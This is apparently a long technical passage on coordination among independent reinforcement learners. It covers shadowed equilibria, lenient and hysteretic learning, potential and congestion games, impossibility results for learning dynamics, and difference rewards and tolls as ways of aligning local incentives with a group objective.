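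*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) also reports mixed results, in simulations of predators and prey. Predators that chose the joint action rated best in a learned table escaped an inferior equilibrium in only one setting, a 5 × 5 grid with faster prey. On an 8 × 8 grid, the same method slowed them down. The table rated untried joint actions best, and the larger grid had many more of them.

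### Five obstacles to coordination

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, list five reasons why independent learners with a common reward fail to coordinate. One is the trap in the climbing game, which they call a shadowed equilibrium. An equilibrium is shadowed by another joint action if the worst reward after one learner deviates alone is lower from the equilibrium than from the other joint action. A lone deviation from (a, a) can give the pair a reward as low as −30, whereas the worst reward after a lone deviation from (c, c) is 0. So (c, c) shadows (a, a), as well as (b, b).

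The penalty game adds the problem of selecting between equally good equilibria, where two learners can each choose sensibly and still mismatch. A third difficulty, which the writer and the reader faced, is that the environment changes as the partners learn. A fourth is that rewards can be random. A learner that receives 0 after a run of high payoffs cannot tell whether its partner has changed policy, its partner is exploring for one round, or the payoff varied by chance.

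The remaining obstacle is exploration by the others. If each of n learners explores with probability ε in a round, the probability that at least one of them explores is

1 − (1 − ε)^n.

If two learners each explore 5 per cent of the time, at least one of them is exploring in just under 10 per cent of rounds. With 20 learners, this rises to 64 per cent. Suppose a team of 20 receives 10 when all members take the right action and 0 otherwise, and each member also has a safe action that yields 5 whatever the others do. Even if all the others have already found their right actions, there are only 38 per cent of rounds in which none of those 19 is exploring. A member that takes its own right action therefore receives 3.8 on average, so the safe action looks better, and the team can unlearn an optimum it has already found. To keep the group's exploration at 10 per cent, each of the 20 could explore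 in only about one round in 190.

Wei and Luke observed this in a version of the climbing game with random payoffs. After about 2,000 steps, action a had the highest estimate for both learners. But both were still exploring. Their estimates for a fell, and by about step 2,500 the pair had switched from (a, a) to (c, c). Ending exploration abruptly at a well-chosen temperature prevented most such switches, but not all, because the two learners do not stop exploring at the same moment.

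The amount of exploration also mattered when Matignon and colleagues tested plain Q-learners on the penalty game with k = −100. They started the learners at a temperature of 5,000 and multiplied it by a fixed factor after every round. With a factor of 0.9, none of 1,000 trials ended at a payoff of 10. The success rate was 62 per cent with a factor of 0.99, 97 per cent with 0.997, and 73 per cent with 0.998. An engineer who did not already know the best payoff would have trouble finding the right factor, or noticing that the chosen one was wrong.

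The difficulty depends on more than the number of learners. In a larger penalty game with random payoffs, the success rate of plain Q-learners fell from 98 per cent with three learners to 6 per cent with four. But Matignon and colleagues also simulated a surface of 270 actuators that had to push an object to a goal, and plain Q-learners did fairly well on that task. After 300 trials they needed about 20 steps, compared with 3 for the best policy. At most 16 actuators touch the object or are next to it at any moment, so most of the exploration elsewhere on the surface doesn't affect the reward.

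### Learning less from bad outcomes

A learner can give a low reward less weight when its partner may have caused it. The extreme version is optimistic learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller proposed in 2000 as distributed Q-learning. Each learner remembers only the highest value it has seen for each action. In the climbing game, the row learner's estimates become 11, 7 and 5, and the column learner's become 11, 7 and 6, so both choose a. A learner also keeps its current choice until another action's estimate is strictly higher, which stops two learners from wavering between equally good equilibria. Lauer and Riedmiller proved that this rule finds the best joint policy in games without randomness.

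Hysteretic learning is more moderate. The learner uses one learning rate when a reward is above its estimate and a smaller one when it is below. Matignon and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.01. An estimate then settles where the upward and downward movements balance. For action a against a random partner, the balance is

10 · (11 − Q) = (Q + 30) + (Q − 0),

which gives Q = 6.7, compared with a true average of −6.3. The row learner's other two estimates settle at 4.8 for b and 4.2 for c, and the column learner's at 3.3 and 5.4, so a comes out on top for both. The same calculation shows how lopsided the rates have to be. Unless the larger one is more than seven times the smaller one, the column learner still prefers c.

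A lenient learner becomes less lenient with experience. In Wei and Luke's version, each action has its own temperature T, which starts at 50 and falls by 0.5 per cent each time the learner takes the action. The learner always updates its estimate of an action's value when the reward is at or above that estimate, but when the reward is lower, it updates only with probability 1 − e^(−1/(θT)), where θ sets how long the leniency lasts. With θ = 1, that probability is 2 per cent at the start, 39 per cent after about 640 uses of the action, and 86 per cent after about 920. The learner therefore behaves like an optimist early on, when its partners are mostly exploring, and later averages its rewards as a plain Q-learner does.

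Matignon and colleagues compared several such rules over 500 trials per game, with settings they had tuned by trial and error. The table gives the percentage of trials that ended at a best joint action. In the third column of results, the payoff of 7 at (b, b) becomes 14 or 0 with equal probability. In the fourth, every payoff is random but has the same average as before.

| Rule | Penalty game, k = −100 | Climbing game | One random payoff | All payoffs random |
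|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 97 | 16 | not tested | not tested |
| Optimistic | 100 | 100 | 7 | not tested |
| Hysteretic | 100 | 100 | 82 | 0 |
| Recursive FMQ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 58 |
| WoLF-PHC | 0 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

WoLF-PHC, short for "win or learn fast policy hill climbing", changes its policy quickly when it is doing worse than its own past average and slowly otherwise. It was designed for competitive games and has no mechanism for avoiding shadowed equilibria.

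### Why random rewards mislead optimists

A single random payoff is enough to reduce the optimistic rule's success rate from 100 per cent to 7. An optimistic learner that has once received 14 from b will always value b at 14, above the maximum of 11 from a. A hysteretic learner has a milder form of the same problem. If the pair is playing (b, b), its estimate for b settles at 12.7, although the average payoff there is 7. Because 12.7 is also above 11, the learner ranks this inferior equilibrium above the best one.

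Recursive FMQ ("frequency maximum Q-value") avoids this by valuing an action at a mixture of its average and maximum rewards. The weight on the maximum is the fraction of times the learner has received it. At (b, b) the learner receives the maximum of 14 half the time, so b is worth 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 14 = 10.5, just below 11. The method applies only to games that repeat the same situation in every round.

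Wei and Luke ran their own comparison, with 10,000 runs per game and settings tuned for each rule and each game. These are their success rates in per cent:

| Rule | Climbing game | One random payoff | All payoffs random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 17 | 18 | 18 |
| Optimistic | 100 | 28 | 39 |
| Hysteretic | 100 | 75 | 26 |
| Lenient | 100 | 99 | 90 |

The two studies' results are close for plain Q-learning in the original game, at 16 and 17 per cent, but differ more for hysteretic learning when all payoffs are random. Lenient learning holds up best in this table because it eventually returns to averages, which random payoffs do not distort. It still needs a suitable θ, which Wei and Luke set to 10 million for the original game and 10 for the version in which every payoff is random.

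Ignoring bad outcomes hurts a learner when its own actions cause some of them. Matignon and colleagues had two simulated predators hunt one prey, with penalties for colliding and for attacking without support. Over the last 1,000 trials, the optimistic predators incurred 6,109 penalties, compared with 2,325 for plain Q-learners. The optimistic predators made about 25 captures per trial, more than the plain Q-learners, but hysteretic predators made about 40.

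Both learners also have to be lenient. Sullivan, Panait and colleagues (2005) paired different learning rules in *Can Good Learners Always Compensate for Poor Learners?* With one random payoff, two lenient learners found the best joint action in 998 of 1,000 runs on average, and two plain Q-learners in about 469. A lenient learner paired with a plain one succeeded in fewer than one run in 1,000. The plain learner counted every early loss against a and b and soon settled on c. By the time the lenient learner had accurate estimates, its best reply was also c. An engineer who upgrades a team one part at a time could therefore make it perform worse before it improves.

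### The same failure in deep networks

These games are tiny, but the failure persists in modern systems, which replace the table of estimates with a neural network. *QSIM* (2026) uses a version of the climbing game as a hard test and reports that many algorithms settle at safer equilibria to avoid the penalty of −30. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses both of Claus and Boutilier's games to test agents that run on a language model.

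Corrado and Hanna (2025), in *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies*, studied policy-gradient learners, which adjust a network's weights in the direction that raises expected reward. Their tasks included the climbing and penalty games, one task in which two agents must push a boulder together, and one in which they must collect food together. In most of these tasks, the average adjustment at the start of training moves the agents away from the best outcome. In the boulder task, for example, an agent that pushes is usually penalized for pushing alone, because its partner is unlikely to help at first.

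Corrado and Hanna then changed the payoffs so that the expected adjustment did point the right way, and some runs still failed. They explain this with a game in which two agents choose A or B. Both receive 12 at (A, A) and 2 at (B, B). If the choices differ, the agent that chose A receives 0 and the other receives 6. Against a partner that chooses at random, A earns 6 on average and B earns 4, so both agents should move towards A. But suppose that in four rounds the agents happen to play (A, B) twice and (B, A) twice. Each has tried both actions equally often and has always received 0 for A and 6 for B, so both move towards B. The error comes from how their choices happened to be paired, which neither agent can detect from its own record.

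Corrado and Hanna's remedy is a central sampler that picks the joint actions during training and favours those that have come up too rarely. Over 100 runs per task, it raised the success rate by 19 percentage points in the boulder task, 15 in a small grid world and 10 in the food task. The agents act separately after training, but they no longer train independently. Corrado and Hanna also acknowledge that the method is limited because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

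Others have returned to optimism and tried to give it a firmer basis. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces an action's average reward with (1/β) · log E[e^(βr)], where E is the average over the possible rewards r. For β near zero this is the ordinary average, and for large β it approaches the maximum. One test used a small grid where one meeting place is best but carries a penalty of 10 if a partner goes elsewhere, and another is worse but safer. Ordinary learners concentrated on the safer place and risk-seeking ones on the best. Both kinds learned from exact values, so sampling noise can't explain the difference. On a harder task, in which two agents balance a ball on a table, the gain was slight. The best risk-seeking setting averaged 169.2 over 10 runs, compared with 167.9 for hysteretic learning and 167.1 for plain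 Q-learning, whose scores varied by about 4 points from run to run.

In the climbing game, this measure makes action a the most attractive to both learners against a random partner once β exceeds about 0.13. But like the older optimistic rules, it rewards variation whatever its source, so random payoffs can mislead the learners. If the payoff at (b, b) is 14 or 0 with equal probability, the row learner, from an even start, prefers c at low values of β and b at higher ones, but never a.

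## What does the group maximise when each member has its own reward?

In a team, the expected payoff never falls under the mean dynamics. Learners with different rewards sometimes climb a common function too. Theorem 3.3 of the 1994 paper by Sastry, Phansalkar and Thathachar gives a condition for this. It requires a bounded function F of everyone's probabilities whose slopes are proportional to the learners' expected rewards:

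∂F/∂p_iq = c_i · h_iq for every learner i and action q,

where each c_i is a positive constant. If such an F exists, the mean dynamics lead to a Nash equilibrium from any start in which every action is possible. The proof repeats the team calculation with F in place of the expected payoff. F rises at a rate equal to the sum, over all learners, of c_i times the variance of h_iq, and it stops rising only at a stationary point. The constants allow for rewards on different scales. If an engineer doubles one learner's rewards, that learner moves faster, but the group still climbs the same F.

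### From Theorem 3.3 to potential games

The condition can be loosened so that the slopes of F only have to match the differences between the rewards of a learner's own actions. This is enough because the mean dynamics, dp_iq/dt = p_iq (h_iq − g_i), contain only the difference between an action's expected reward, h_iq, and the learner's average, g_i. If the engineer adds to learner i's reward an amount that depends on what the others do but not on what learner i does, h_iq and g_i change by the same amount and the equation stays the same.

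Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley studied games with this property in 1996. A game is an exact potential game if there is a function φ of the joint action such that, whenever one learner switches from action s to action q and the others keep their actions, φ changes by exactly as much as that learner's reward. If F is the expected value of φ, the relaxed condition holds with every c_i equal to 1, so the proof covers all exact potential games, including teams, where φ is G.

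Some authors define potential games more loosely. *Game Theoretic Learning for Distributed Autonomous Systems* (Shamma, 2009) requires only that φ rise, by any amount, whenever the switching learner's reward rises. This condition is enough when learners switch one at a time, each to an action that increases its reward, but not for the variance argument, because expected rewards average over many joint actions, so the sizes of the changes matter as well as their signs.

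Adding a constant to every reward leaves the mean dynamics unchanged, but it can change how the automata behave. For example, an automaton with rewards of 1 and 0.8 for its two actions has the same mean dynamics as one with rewards of 0.2 and 0. The first can lock onto its worse action, and often does when the step size is large, while the second cannot because it never reinforces that action.

### The group can climb the wrong function

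Nothing in the theorem ties F to the designer's objective. Return to the writer and reader of the data system, with G equal to 1.0 at (new, new), 0.6 at (old, old) and 0.2 at a mismatch. Suppose each automaton receives G plus a private bonus of 0.3 whenever it picks "old", perhaps because the old format saves it some work. The potential function is then G plus the bonuses paid:

| | Reader: new | Reader: old |
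|---|---|---|
| Writer: new | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Writer: old | 0.5 | 1.2 |

Both modes are still equilibria. At (new, new), an automaton that switches alone gains 0.3 in bonus and loses 0.8 in G. But the higher peak of the potential is now at (old, old), and the bonuses make (new, new) harder to reach. If two automata start with the same probability of choosing new, that probability must now be above 7/12 for them to reach (new, new), up from 1/3 without the bonuses. Starting at 1/2 therefore leads to a payoff of 0.6 instead of 1.0. An engineer who checked only that the best joint action was still an equilibrium would miss this change.

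In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best joint action is not an equilibrium at all. Let two programs share a network link, each sending data politely or aggressively. The table gives the first program's reward, then the second's:

| | Second: polite | Second: aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| First: polite | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| First: aggressive | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.3 |

Each program earns more by being aggressive, whatever the other does. The game has an exact potential, which gives the group a common function to climb, although people sometimes use the game as an example of a group without one. The potential is 0 when both programs are polite, 0.3 when one is aggressive, and 0.5 when both are. Suppose the designer wants a high total reward. From any start in which both actions are possible, the expected potential rises at every moment towards 0.5, while the expected total reward falls towards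 0.6, half of what two polite programs would earn.

A learning rule that is better at finding the maximum of the potential does not help here. In a rule that Lawrence Blume analysed in 1993, one learner at a time reconsiders its action and picks each option with probability proportional to e^(reward/T), where T is again a temperature. Shamma recounts that, in the long run, the group spends a share of its time at each joint action proportional to e^(φ/T). With T = 0.05, the two programs would both be aggressive about 96 per cent of the time and both polite about once in 23,000 rounds.

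### Two roads

Congestion games are the best-known family of potential games. Each player chooses one or more resources, such as roads or network links, and the cost of a resource depends only on how many players use it. Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that these games always have a potential. If σ_r players use resource r and each of them pays c_r(σ_r), the potential and the total cost are

φ = Σ_r [ c_r(1) + c_r(2) + … + c_r(σ_r) ] and G = Σ_r σ_r · c_r(σ_r).

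These are costs, so the learners push φ down and the designer wants G to be low. When a driver switches roads, φ loses the last term for the old road and gains a new last term for the new one. These terms are the driver's cost before and after the move, so φ changes by exactly the change in the driver's own cost. The change in G also includes the change in cost for everyone else on the two roads.

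An example by the economist Arthur Pigou shows how far apart the two functions can be. Many drivers travel between the same two places. The first road always costs 1. The second is narrow and costs x, the share of drivers who use it. With so many drivers that no single one affects x noticeably, the potential and the average cost are

φ = x²/2 + (1 − x) and G = x² + (1 − x).

The slope of φ is x − 1, which is negative until everybody is on the narrow road. The average cost is then 1, the same as if that road did not exist. The slope of G is 2x − 1, so the average cost is lowest at x = 1/2, where it is 0.75. The slopes differ by x, which is the extra cost that one more driver on the narrow road imposes on the drivers already there. No driver's own reward includes this extra cost, but a toll of the same size would add it.

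Now suppose every driver is a learning automaton whose reward is 1 minus its cost, and all start with the same probability x of taking the second road. The mean dynamics are approximately dx/dt = x(1 − x)². If x starts at 0.1, the average cost falls from 0.91 to 0.75 as x reaches 0.5, then climbs back towards 1. Meanwhile φ falls throughout, from 0.905 to 0.625 at x = 0.5 and then towards 0.5. The later rise in cost is slow because the advantage of the second road shrinks as it fills. With a step size of 0.01, x takes about 1,000 rounds to go from 0.5 to 0.9 and another 9,000 or so to reach 0.99. An engineer who stopped the test after a few hundred rounds could easily approve the system, having seen mostly the initial improvement.

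### How much can selfish routing cost?

Pigou's roads cost 4/3 of the optimum at equilibrium. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that this is the worst possible ratio, on any network, as long as the cost of each road has the form a·f + b, where f is the amount of traffic on it and a and b are not negative. There is a short proof. Let f stand for the equilibrium traffic on each road and x for any other way of routing the same drivers. At equilibrium no driver can find a cheaper route, so if the costs stayed frozen at their equilibrium values, rerouting everyone would save nothing:

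Σ (a·f + b) · f ≤ Σ (a·f + b) · x.

Since (x − f/2)² is never negative, f·x is at most x² + f²/4. Substituting this bound shows that the right-hand side is at most Σ (a·x² + b·x) + ¼ Σ a·f². The first sum is the total cost of the other routing, and the second term is at most a quarter of the equilibrium cost. So three quarters of the equilibrium cost is at most the cost of any other routing, including the best one.

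The bound assumes that delay grows linearly with traffic. If the delay on the narrow road is x¹⁰ instead of x, it stays near zero until the road is almost full. The average delay at equilibrium is still 1, but the best routing puts about 79 per cent of drivers on the narrow road and reduces the average to about 0.28, so the ratio is about 3.5. The ratio grows without limit as the power increases. The bound also assumes that each driver has a negligible effect on traffic. If there are finitely many players and each adds noticeably to the load, as when a dozen automata share a few servers, the worst ratio for linear delays is 5/2.

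These ratios limit how bad any equilibrium can be, because a congestion game's potential and its total cost are built from the same cost functions. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no such limit, because a designer can make mutual politeness any number of times more valuable than mutual aggression and still leave each program with a reason to be aggressive.

### Potential games with changing states

In a Markov game, the learners' joint action determines their current rewards and influences the next state, and each learner tries to maximise its own long-run reward. The game is a Markov potential game if, whenever one learner alone changes its policy, a single function shared by all learners changes by exactly as much as that learner's long-run reward. A game can fail this condition even if each state is a potential game on its own. Suppose the writer and reader choose formats in a first state that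 gives no reward. A match leads to a state that rewards only the writer, and a mismatch leads to one that rewards only the reader. The rewards in each state don't depend on the actions taken there, so each state is trivially a potential game, but the writer and reader have directly opposed interests. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2022) drew attention to this gap and proved that independent policy-gradient learners approach a Nash equilibrium when the whole game has a potential. With exact gradients, they need at most on the order of 1/ε² updates, where ε is the most that any learner could still gain by changing alone. *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reduced this to order 1/ε for a different gradient rule, under some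 further assumptions. Neither result establishes how good the equilibrium is for the designer.

### When no common function exists

For two learners with two actions each, the following test shows whether the game has an exact potential. The learners take turns switching actions until they return to the joint action they started from, and the change in the switching learner's reward is added up over the four switches. If the game has an exact potential, the sum is zero, because the potential changes by the same amount as the reward at each switch and ends at its starting value.

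The group has no potential if the reader receives G and the writer is rewarded only for speed, with 0.9 for the old format and 0.5 for the new. Starting from (new, new), the writer's switch to "old" raises the writer's reward by 0.4, and the reader's switch to "old" then raises the reader's reward by 0.4. The writer's switch back lowers its reward by 0.4, and the reader's switch back raises its reward by 0.8. These changes total 1.2, but a potential requires a total of zero. Rescaling the rewards cannot make the total zero, because the writer's changes already cancel and the reader's do not. The pair still settles at (old, old), so a group can converge without a potential.

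The pair with opposed rewards, who are playing the game economists call matching pennies, does not settle. The four joint actions form a cycle in which each switch raises the switching automaton's reward from 0.1 to 0.9. A potential would have to rise by 0.8 at each switch, or 3.2 over the whole cycle, and still return to its starting value. This is impossible, so the game has no potential.

If x and y are again the probabilities that the writer and the reader pick "new", the mean dynamics are

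dx/dt = 0.8 · x(1 − x)(2y − 1) and dy/dt = −0.8 · y(1 − y)(2x − 1).

The product x(1 − x) · y(1 − y) stays constant along every path, which can be checked by differentiating its logarithm. The paths are therefore closed loops around the only equilibrium, (1/2, 1/2). Small loops take about 16 units of time, or 1,600 rounds at a step size of 0.01. Over a complete loop, x and y both average exactly 1/2, and the formats match half of the time, as they would at the equilibrium. An engineer who looked only at long-run averages would not notice that the behaviour was still cycling.

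Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, warn more generally that learning rules with good guarantees for their average behaviour can cycle, diverge or even be chaotic from day to day. With two learners and two actions each, the mean dynamics have only two variables and their paths cannot cross, so at worst they follow something close to a loop. A third learner or a third action removes this limit. Milionis and colleagues cite a proof that replicator dynamics can trace arbitrarily complicated paths even in two-player games, as well as numerical studies in which chaos appears typical.

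If a group does not approach an equilibrium, we can still ask which behaviour it might keep returning to. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* (Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2018) proposes the chain recurrent set as an answer. This set contains every point to which the dynamics can return with the help of arbitrarily small nudges. In a potential game, learning raises the potential and nudges that small can't bring it back down, so the set contains only the stationary points. In matching pennies, a series of nudges can move the pair from any loop to any other, so the set contains every possible combination of probabilities and is of little use to an engineer as a prediction.

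### Barriers that stop the automata from freezing

Actual automata do not stay on one loop. When x moves by a random amount Δ, the quantity x(1 − x) falls by Δ² on top of the change that the equation predicts. The loops near the equilibrium therefore tend to widen until the pair freezes.

In *Solving Two-Person Zero-Sum Stochastic Games With Incomplete Information Using Learning Automata*, Yazidi, Silvestre and Oommen make a small change to linear reward-inaction so that each automaton keeps trying both actions. After a win, the probability of the action just taken moves towards p_max, a number slightly below 1, and the probability of the other action moves towards p_min = 1 − p_max. Neither probability can therefore reach 0 or 1.

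They tested the rule on a game in which one player's win is the other's loss. The first player wins with these probabilities:

| | Second: action 1 | Second: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First: action 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| First: action 2 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

At the only equilibrium, the first player takes action 1 with probability 0.579 and the second with probability 0.737. With p_max = 0.99 and a step size of 0.00001, the probabilities spiralled towards this point over 30 million rounds. With p_max = 1, which is ordinary linear reward-inaction, computer rounding made the probabilities exactly 0 or 1 after about 6.8 million rounds.

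The spiral follows from the equations. Without barriers, the mean dynamics near the equilibrium are a pure rotation, with no pull inwards or outwards. The barriers add a weak inward pull. The partial derivatives that Yazidi and colleagues give imply that the distance to the resting point shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every 1/(b · p_min) rounds. For their settings that is 10 million rounds, in which the players go round the equilibrium about three times. A larger p_min would speed this up but move the resting point further from the equilibrium. In another test, with p_max = 0.999 and a step size of 0.001, the long-run average was about 0.002 away from the equilibrium.

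The barriers solve only part of the problem. They would not help an engineer who wanted the writer's and reader's formats to match, because the formats match half of the time both at the equilibrium and on the loops. Where a game has two pure equilibria, the barriers do not select the better one. *Adaptive Learning with Artificial Barriers Yielding Nash Equilibria in General Games* extends the method beyond opposed rewards and reports that the automata usually went to whichever pure equilibrium was closer to their starting point. Both proofs are for two players with two actions each.

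### Could a better rule always reach an equilibrium?

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that a large class of rules cannot guarantee convergence to Nash equilibrium in every game. A rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoff function, but not on the other players' payoff functions. Learning automata use even less information, since they do not see the others' strategies. The theorem assumes that strategies change smoothly and without randomness, that the change depends only on the current strategies, and that small disturbances near the equilibrium die out exponentially. It does not assume that players try to improve their payoffs.

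One of their proofs uses a game by the economist James Jordan. Three players stand in a circle, and each has two actions and wants to choose differently from the next player. In the only equilibrium, all three choose each action with probability 1/2. Suppose player 3's payoffs change slightly. Player 3 wants to mismatch player 1, so at the new equilibrium player 1's probability must shift to some value y that makes player 3 indifferent again, while the other two stay at 1/2. Under a rule that always finds the equilibrium, player 1 must stop adjusting at (y, 1/2, 1/2) in the changed game. But player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, and an uncoupled rule cannot use player 3's payoffs to adjust player 1's behaviour. Player 1 must therefore also stop adjusting at (y, 1/2, 1/2) in the original game, where that point is not an equilibrium.

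This holds for every y near 1/2. So if player 1 moves away from 1/2 while the others stay there, player 1 has no tendency to move back, and by the same argument neither do players 2 and 3. The three diagonal entries of the matrix that describes how small disturbances grow or shrink are therefore zero. The disturbances die out only if all the eigenvalues of this matrix have negative real parts. That is impossible here, because the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which is zero. So the rule cannot bring the players back to the equilibrium of the original game.

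The theorem shows that no rule works in all games, or even in all games close to Jordan's. It does not exclude rules that work in special families of games, and Hart and Mas-Colell list two-player potential games, two-player games with directly opposed payoffs, and games that players can solve by discarding inferior actions step by step. They suggest that membership in such a family can itself carry information about the other players' payoffs. In a team, for example, all learners share one payoff function, so a learner that knows its own knows everyone's. An engineer who sets the rewards can choose them so that the game belongs to a family where learning works, and does not need a rule that also works in Jordan's game.

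Uncoupled rules can also reach a weaker kind of equilibrium, the correlated equilibrium, in every game. Here a shared signal, such as a traffic light, gives each player a recommended action, and no player gains by ignoring the recommendation. Hart and Mas-Colell remark that some coordination seems to be necessary, either in the equilibrium concept or in the rule.

### An obstacle even with full information

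Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, dropped the restriction on information. Their rules may use every player's payoffs. They still have to be continuous and deterministic, depend only on the current strategies, and stay put at every Nash equilibrium. Convergence here means that some continuous function V falls whenever the players are not at an equilibrium and has the same value at all equilibria that are connected to each other. For the following game, no such rule exists:

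| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine joint actions are equilibria. At (row 1, column 1), the column player can shift gradually to column 3 without losing any reward, and every mixture along the way is an equilibrium. The row player can then shift to row 2 in the same way. If the players keep alternating, they pass through all six and return to the start, so the equilibria form a closed loop in the space of all strategies.

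That space has no holes, so a sheet can span the loop like a soap film across a wire ring. If the rule converged in the required sense, it would eventually carry the whole sheet into a thin tube around the loop. The sheet's edge would stay fixed because it consists of equilibria. But a sheet with that edge cannot fit inside the tube without tearing, and a continuous rule cannot tear it, so the rule cannot converge in that sense. Milionis and colleagues make this argument rigorous with the Conley index, a topological tool that detects holes.

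The game is rare, because almost any small change in its payoffs breaks the loop into separate equilibria. A trivial rule then converges by computing one equilibrium in advance and moving straight towards it, but nobody knows a fast general method for computing one. Allowing approximate equilibria does not entirely remove the obstacle. In the 2022 version by Milionis and colleagues, the impossibility extends to equilibria at which each player could still gain a small amount ε, up to about 0.09 when payoffs range from 0 to 1, and it then covers a range of games around this one. As noted in the 2023 paper, this extension needs the stronger assumption that the rule stays put at every approximate equilibrium.

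Neither impossibility theorem applies to random rules. Players that keep jumping to random strategies will eventually come close to an equilibrium, although the search can take exponentially long. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) studies random uncoupled rules, at least one of which converges almost certainly to approximate equilibria. Linear reward-inaction is also random, but with a small step it follows its deterministic mean dynamics for a long time, and Hart and Mas-Colell's earlier theorem does apply to those dynamics.

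Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that the 2023 theorem needs both its exceptional game and its strict definition of convergence. They conjecture that the real barrier is the computation required at each step, rather than topology. If a rule reached an equilibrium in every game, and players could always compute its direction of movement quickly, then equilibria themselves would be quick to compute, which most computer scientists doubt. The conjecture says this would hold even if the rule took exponentially many steps. Biggar and colleagues proved versions of it for two families of rules, and for rules that come with an easily computed function that always falls, as φ does on Pigou's roads. The general conjecture is open, and they showed that the usual method of proof, which treats the rule as a black box and only queries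 it at chosen points, is unlikely to settle it.

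## Can local rewards be designed so that self-interested learning serves the whole?

An engineer who sets the learners' rewards can make G the potential function that the group climbs. Giving every learner G itself achieves this, but in a large group a shared reward mostly reflects what the other learners did. In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) looked for rewards that meet two conditions. The first is alignment, which means that a change in one learner's behaviour should raise its reward exactly when it raises G. They call a system with this property "factored". The second is learnability, which they measure as how strongly a learner's reward responds to that learner's behaviour, divided by how strongly it responds to everyone else's.

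Aligning a learner's reward with the whole system's objective conflicts with making that reward depend only on the learner's own choices. If the writer's reward depended only on the writer's choice, it would always favour the same format, although the better format depends on the reader's software. An aligned reward for the writer therefore has to depend on the reader too. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* states the general result that a group usually cannot be factored (every member's reward is aligned with the whole) and also have infinite learnability for every member (each reward depends only on that member's own choices).

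### Subtracting what the others did

The difference reward keeps the alignment and removes much of the others' influence. For learner i it is

D_i(a) = G(a) − G(a with learner i's action replaced by a fixed default).

Wolpert and colleagues call it the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. The second term does not depend on what learner i does. If learner i switches from action s to action q while the others keep their actions, the second term cancels, and

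D_i(q, others) − D_i(s, others) = G(q, others) − G(s, others).

The group therefore has G as its exact potential, and the mean dynamics climb it.

Difference rewards produce the same mean dynamics as giving every learner G, because they differ from G by an amount that depends only on the other learners. The basins of attraction are therefore unchanged. If the writer and the reader receive difference rewards with "old" as the default, each earns 0 at (old, old) and −0.4 after switching alone, so the inferior mode is still an equilibrium. In the climbing game, with c as the default, the row learner's average rewards against a random partner become −8 for a, −7.3 for b and 0 for c. Each is 5/3 lower than before, so c still has the highest average. Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, accordingly claim only that the equilibria of a factored group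 are local maxima of G.

### How much noise disappears

In Pigou's two-road example with 100 drivers, the wide road takes 1 unit of time and the narrow road takes a time equal to the share of drivers on it. Each driver currently takes the narrow road with probability 0.3. If m of the other 99 drivers are on the narrow road, a driver who takes it instead of the wide road changes the total travel time by (2m + 1)/100 − 1. Since m averages 29.7, this reduces the total by about 0.4 on average.

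A driver that learns from the total cost has to detect this saving while the other drivers' choices vary the total with a standard deviation of about 1.8. Comparing the average total for each road would take about 170 trials of each before the saving was twice the standard error. With the wide road as the default, the difference reward is exactly 0 on the wide road and averages 0.4 on the narrow road, with a standard deviation of 0.09, so a single trial is nearly always enough to show which road is better for the group.

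At the same step size, an automaton also drifts towards the better road nearly 13 times as fast with the difference reward as with the shared reward. Its rewards must be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The total cost varies between 75 and 100, so the saving changes the rescaled shared reward by only 0.016. The difference reward varies between −0.99 and 0.99, so the same saving changes its rescaled value by 0.2. Lock-in remains possible, because the rescaled reward for the wide road is 0.5, not zero.

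### Tolls

The difference reward on the narrow road can be written as 1 − (m + 1)/100 − m/100. The first two terms are what the driver saves by leaving the wide road. The last is the harm to the m other drivers on the narrow road, 1/100 each. An engineer can therefore create the same incentive by letting each driver keep its own saving and charging it a toll equal to the harm, which economists call a Pigouvian tax. Wolpert and Tumer note that a difference reward whose default amounts to removing the learner is closely related to this idea.

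With very many drivers, the toll equals x, the share of drivers on the narrow road. That road then costs 2x including the toll, so the two roads balance at the best split, x = 1/2. If the engineer rescales the rewards to lie between 0 and 1, the mean dynamics become dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1/2 − x). Starting from 0.1 with a step size of 0.01, x reaches 0.49 after about 1,700 rounds and then stays near 1/2. Without the toll, it passed 1/2 and moved slowly towards 1.

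The toll has drawbacks. Each driver's delay and toll still add up to 1, as before, so the whole gain is in the toll revenue, which averages 0.25 per driver. The designer can refund it, but only in a way that doesn't depend on which road a driver chose. The designer also has to know how much delay each driver causes. A constant toll of 0.5 would balance the roads too, but the designer would already have to know the best split to choose that number.

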